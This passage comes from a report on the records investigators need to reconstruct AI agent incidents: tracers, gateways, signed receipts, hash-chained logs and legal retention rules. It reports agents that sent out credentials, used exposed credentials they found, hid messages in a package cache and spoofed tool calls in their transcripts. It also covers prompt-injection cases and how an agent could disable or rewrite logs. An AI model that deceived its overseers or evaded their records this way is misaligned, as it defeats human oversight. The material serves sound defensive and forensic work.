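| Network log: a connection to an unfamiliar server | 90% | 20% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| Operating system log: the agent's process connects to that server just after reading the file | 90% | 2% | 31% | 0.10% |
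| Receiving server's log: the credential arrives | 90% | 0.01% | 98.9% | 0.10% |

The last three records are equally likely to reveal that a credential was sent, but they differ in how often the evidence has an innocent cause. Agents routinely connect to unfamiliar servers, whereas a particular credential seldom reaches a server unless someone sent it there. Unfortunately, whoever runs the receiving server holds the most convincing record, that of the credential's arrival.

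### Recording at the operating-system level

Operating system traces can fill gaps left by a harness that logs only its own tool calls. If an agent runs a script that opens ten files, the harness may record one command, while a tracer can record each file opened.

The tool in *AgentSight* uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. It works in three steps:

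1. It attaches to the functions that an encryption library uses to send and receive data. There it can copy the agent's prompts and the model's replies in readable form.
2. It records the processes that the agent and its descendants start, the files they open and the connections they make.
3. It links replies to later events using process ancestry, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both.

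In one test, an agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send another server a file listing the machine's user accounts. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model then read the merged record and identified the attack.

The researchers also timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with the tool and three times without it.

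| Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown was 2.9 percent. With so few runs, some of this may be ordinary variation in how quickly the model replied, but the slowdown was clearly small. The evaluation did not measure what share of events the tool missed, which matters because other tracers lost most events during heavy bursts of activity.

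Some gaps remain even if the tracer drops no events. An agent can use an encryption library that the tracer does not cover, or schedule a job that the system starts later. If the agent works on a remote machine, the local kernel records the connection but not what happens at the other end. The tracer also copies private prompts and passwords into its log, which makes the log a target for theft.

An agent that obtains administrator rights could stop *AgentSight*'s tracer, so the paper's description of the places it monitors as "tamper-proof boundaries" is too strong. Rein argues that developers should treat recording systems as security-critical and agents' transcripts as untrusted input. A transcript could, for example, contain instructions aimed at an AI model that reviews it. Recent tests support this caution. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three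 weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 also found new vulnerabilities.

### Network records

A company can make all outgoing traffic pass through a gateway, a separate machine that logs each connection. An agent that controls its own machine can't edit the gateway's log without also breaking into the gateway. The log can therefore reveal connections that are missing from both the harness's and the operating system's records.

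The amount of data an agent sent can rule out some histories, even without the contents. Suppose an investigator suspects that an agent copied out a 50-megabyte dataset, which compresses to 10 megabytes at best. If the agent sent only 2 megabytes through the gateway and had no other way to send data, it can't have sent the whole dataset. This argument doesn't work for a credential, which may be only 40 characters long and fits into almost any request.

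A log of addresses is less useful when agents misuse a destination they are permitted to contact. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents in the July incident posted messages by creating directories in the package repository's cache, using only the permissions they needed to install software. A log of addresses would have shown many visits to a server the agents were supposed to use, whereas a log of the full requests would probably have contained the messages.

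To read full requests inside encrypted connections, the gateway must decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. This gives whoever runs the gateway access to every password and private document that passes through. A company can limit the exposure by logging full requests only for services where agents can leave data, and logging only addresses, times and volumes for the rest.

### Receipts from outside services

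A receipt is stronger evidence if the service signs it. For each request, the service can record the account, a request number, the time and a fingerprint of the content, then digitally sign the record with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the agent can't produce a valid one without the private key.

The agent may still be able to hide a receipt. Suppose the harness has receipts 1 to 5, and the service confirms that the account's latest request was number 7. Receipts 6 and 7 are missing, and the service's own log may show what those requests were. The investigator should get the latest number directly from the service, because an agent that hid the two receipts could also report that the last request was number 5.

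Receipts narrow the uncertainty most when an investigator wants to know whether an action took effect. A command in a transcript may have failed, and a connection may have carried nothing important, but a signed receipt for an upload shows that the service accepted it. Many services don't issue signed receipts, though, and an agent can use an account that investigators don't know about. Companies can require receipts from their internal services and major suppliers, but not from every website.

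### Snapshots before and after an action

Some actions leave little trace in a log but change something that an investigator can inspect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, and gives the contents of a shopping cart as an example. If the cart was empty before the session and contains a laptop afterwards, someone added the laptop, even if the log has no tool call for adding it.

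Taking a snapshot before and after each tool call, rather than once an hour, makes it easier to tell which call coincided with a change. But snapshots still miss anything an agent changes and restores during one long command. They also can't show whether the agent or a person made a change if both were using the same account.

Saving a full copy of an agent's 20-gigabyte disk for each of 1,000 tool calls would take 20 terabytes. If each call changes 5 megabytes on average, saving only the changes would take 5 gigabytes. Snapshots of outside services are harder to get, because an agent's owner can usually save only what the service displays.

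### Separate credentials for each agent

When several agents share an account, a log of the account's activity can't show which agent did what. If five agents share an account and three requests are unexplained, there are $5^3 = 125$ ways to assign the requests to the agents. Separate credentials for each agent reduce the possible assignments to one, provided nobody has copied or stolen a credential.

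In July 2026, the investigators had to use an AI model to search long transcripts to find out who wrote each sampled message. If every agent had used its own credential and the repository had logged it with each entry, they could have looked this up directly. They would also have known that an agent existed even if its transcript was missing.

A credential identifies whoever holds it, which may not be the agent that received it. The July agents used exposed credentials they had found. A company can limit this problem by issuing credentials that expire after each run and work only from one machine. A copied credential would then fail elsewhere, and the failed attempt would be a useful record.

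The main drawback is administration. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, so software would have to issue and cancel the credentials automatically. That software would be an attractive target, because an agent that could issue credentials could impersonate any other agent.

### Saving the links between records

Investigators often have to guess which records belong together because nobody saved the connection. Wu and colleagues, for example, had to write their program to infer links from shared file names and other strings. The harness often has this information while the agent is running. If it passes the result of call 12 to call 30, it can save "30 used 12".

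The links take up little space. A session with 1,000 tool calls, five links per call and 100 bytes per link needs 500 kilobytes for them. The benefit can be large, as it was when AI readers received the table showing which records an agent's labels referred to.

Wang and colleagues recommend distinguishing links by how they were produced. A link that the harness saved when it passed on a value is better evidence than one that a model inferred afterwards or that the agent declared. Even an accurate link has limits, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as Wang and colleagues point out. And if the harness gives the model 20 documents at once, it can record that the model received them, but not which ones affected its next action.

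### Detecting changes to a log

Someone may later alter the records above. The simplest protection is to number the entries, so that a deletion leaves a gap. But numbering doesn't reveal changes to an entry's text, and an agent that can edit the log can also renumber it.

A hash chain gives stronger protection. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain depends on both the current entry and the previous fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A toy version is enough to show how the chain works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of letters in the new entry, and keep the last two digits:

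$$f_i = (7 f_{i-1} + L_i) \bmod 100, \qquad f_0 = 0.$$

| Entry | Text | Letters | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file | 8 | 7 × 0 + 8 = 8 | 08 |
| 2 | Send credential | 14 | 7 × 8 + 14 = 70 | 70 |
| 3 | Write report | 11 | 7 × 70 + 11 = 501 | 01 |
| 4 | End session | 10 | 7 × 1 + 10 = 17 | 17 |

Suppose the agent deletes entry 2 and renumbers the rest. The investigator recalculates the fingerprint for "Write report" from the entry that now comes before it and gets 7 × 8 + 11 = 67. The log has 01, so something is wrong.

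If the agent changes entry 2 to "Read manual", the entry's fingerprint should be 7 × 8 + 10 = 66, but the log has 70. The agent can make the log consistent again by recalculating the fingerprints from that point on, which gives 66, 73 and 21. To detect the change, the investigator needs a copy of the original last fingerprint, 17, from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

The same copy also shows whether entries are missing from the end of the log. If the agent deletes only entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, but that chain ends in 01 rather than 17.

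| What the agent does | Numbering | Hash chain | Hash chain with the last fingerprint saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes entry 2 and changes nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Changes the text of entry 2 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Changes entry 2 and recalculates the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Sends the credential without logging it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
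| Logs "Read manual" from the start while sending the credential | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows matter most for AI agents. If the harness never logs the send, the chain still correctly links the three entries it does log. If the first version of entry 2 is false, the chain protects the false version. The spoofed tool calls in the July transcripts were false when first logged, so a hash chain would have preserved them without revealing the commands that really ran.

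If the log's fingerprint is sent to another machine every ten minutes, an agent that takes over the logging program can rewrite up to the last ten minutes of entries without leaving a mismatch. Sending it more often shortens that window. If the entries are sent too, a container reset can't erase those copies. The receiving machine can keep them in append-only storage, which blocks edits and deletions unless the agent obtains administrator rights over it.

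The computation required is negligible. The practical difficulty is keeping the second machine separate and checking the chain regularly for mismatches.

### When does a second log help?

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and each of two logs misses 10 percent of them. The chance that both logs miss an action is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}).$$

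The result depends on the last term, which is the chance that log B misses an action that log A has already missed.

| How the logs fail | Actions missing from both |
|---|---|
| Independently | 100 |
| Half of each log's losses have a shared cause | 526 |
| Log B is a copy of log A | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the shared cause removes 500 actions from both logs. Each log then independently loses another 500 of the remaining 9,500, and about 26 of those are missing from both. The second log therefore captures about 474 of the 1,000 actions that the first one misses, instead of 900, which is almost half the benefit lost. This dependence between the logs also makes capture-recapture underestimate how many actions are missing.

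Logs whose accidental failures are independent may still fail together when an agent attacks them. The harness and an operating-system tracer are different programs, so they're unlikely to have the same bug, but an agent with administrator rights can stop both. The agent would need a second break-in to disable a gateway on another machine, and a third to disable a log at another company. A second log therefore adds much less protection than it appears to if a single account can disable both.

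An agent can also evade both logs without attacking either. For example, a harness and a gateway might both miss a message sent through the package repository if both treat requests to it as routine. A second log helps most when it records a different kind of trace from the first, such as a file's arrival rather than the command to send it.

### What investigators ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's output. An investigator can then tell whether the model made a mistake or the software around it failed to pass on an error message. Developers should also keep the exact model version, settings such as random seeds, and a history of changes, so that an investigator can try to rerun the incident.

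The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The public account explains what happened, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and complied anyway. Settling that would require the email, the prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning and details of Copilot's defences. Even then, the reasoning text might leave out the real cause.

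METR made its own proposal on July 28, 2026, the day before its staff began work at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR wanted. Comparing that with the access the investigators got shows which questions they could not answer.

| Access METR proposed | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
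| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, some of them incomplete |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews with OpenAI's researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; earlier training incidents were outside the agreed scope |

The missing access mostly concerned the causes of an agent's behaviour. More complete transcripts could show what an agent did, but not whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. For especially thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and compare its behaviour. These tests would be far more expensive than any of the logs above. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and proposed a narrower one to establish the basic facts first.

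### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

Fuller logs contain more private information, including users' messages, browsing history and passwords. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who need it. This avoids publishing private data unnecessarily, but the company still holds that data, and hackers could steal it.

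For some questions, a company can keep a hash, or fingerprint, of the data instead of the original. For example, if OpenClaw saved a hash of each key that it masks in its logs, an investigator could compare it with the hashes of possible keys to identify the key. An ordinary hash is unsafe for short or predictable data. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so anyone with the log could try them all. The harness can prevent this by using a keyed hash, which can't be calculated without a secret, as long as the agent can't read the secret.

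Some business customers have agreements under which the AI provider keeps none of their data. The paper acknowledges that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggests restricting who qualifies for these agreements. Careful selection may reduce deliberate misuse, but it does little about an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. Having customers keep the logs on their own systems may work better.

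Trade secrets create a different conflict, because investigators may need to see internal models, prompts and software. The paper suggests letting them work at the company's offices or through a specially built connection to the model. OpenAI took the first approach in July and kept the right to redact the published report. It agreed with the investigators at the outset that they could describe the terms of their access. The report also opens with a statement on whether the redactions removed anything important, although readers can't check it.

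Storage is a weaker objection to keeping text than to keeping snapshots or activations. A transcript of 2 million words is about 12 megabytes before compression, so 1,300 of them would fit in about 16 gigabytes. The cost becomes substantial for a provider with many millions of sessions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation begins, and setting a longer default for riskier work, such as handling a user's money. In 2025 it cited Anthropic's practice of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when the company detected a violation.

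A 30-day retention period may be too short for incidents that nobody notices at the time. Outside researchers linked the May 2026 flood of RubyGems packages to OpenAI's agents only in September. A company that had deleted its ordinary logs after 30 days would have had nothing to compare with their evidence.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act directly requires some logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. An agent does not become high-risk just because it can act through tools. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use these systems.

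Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider could therefore keep a log that meets these purposes but lacks some of the prompts or links an investigator would want.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

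Separate EU rules require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a provider with poor logs would have less to report.

California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law's reporting duty requires a developer to record its agents' tool calls or attach a transcript. California does require developers to keep unredacted versions of certain published safety documents for five years, but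 these aren't logs of what agents did.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that mandatory reporting is needed because AI companies know far more about their technology's risks than governments do. Reporting duties narrow that gap only if the company has kept the evidence and describes it accurately. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and has the staff to examine the systems involved. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the July incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Such a body could obtain records a company would prefer not to share, but not logs the company never made or had already deleted. So it would also need rules on what companies must record and how long they must keep it.
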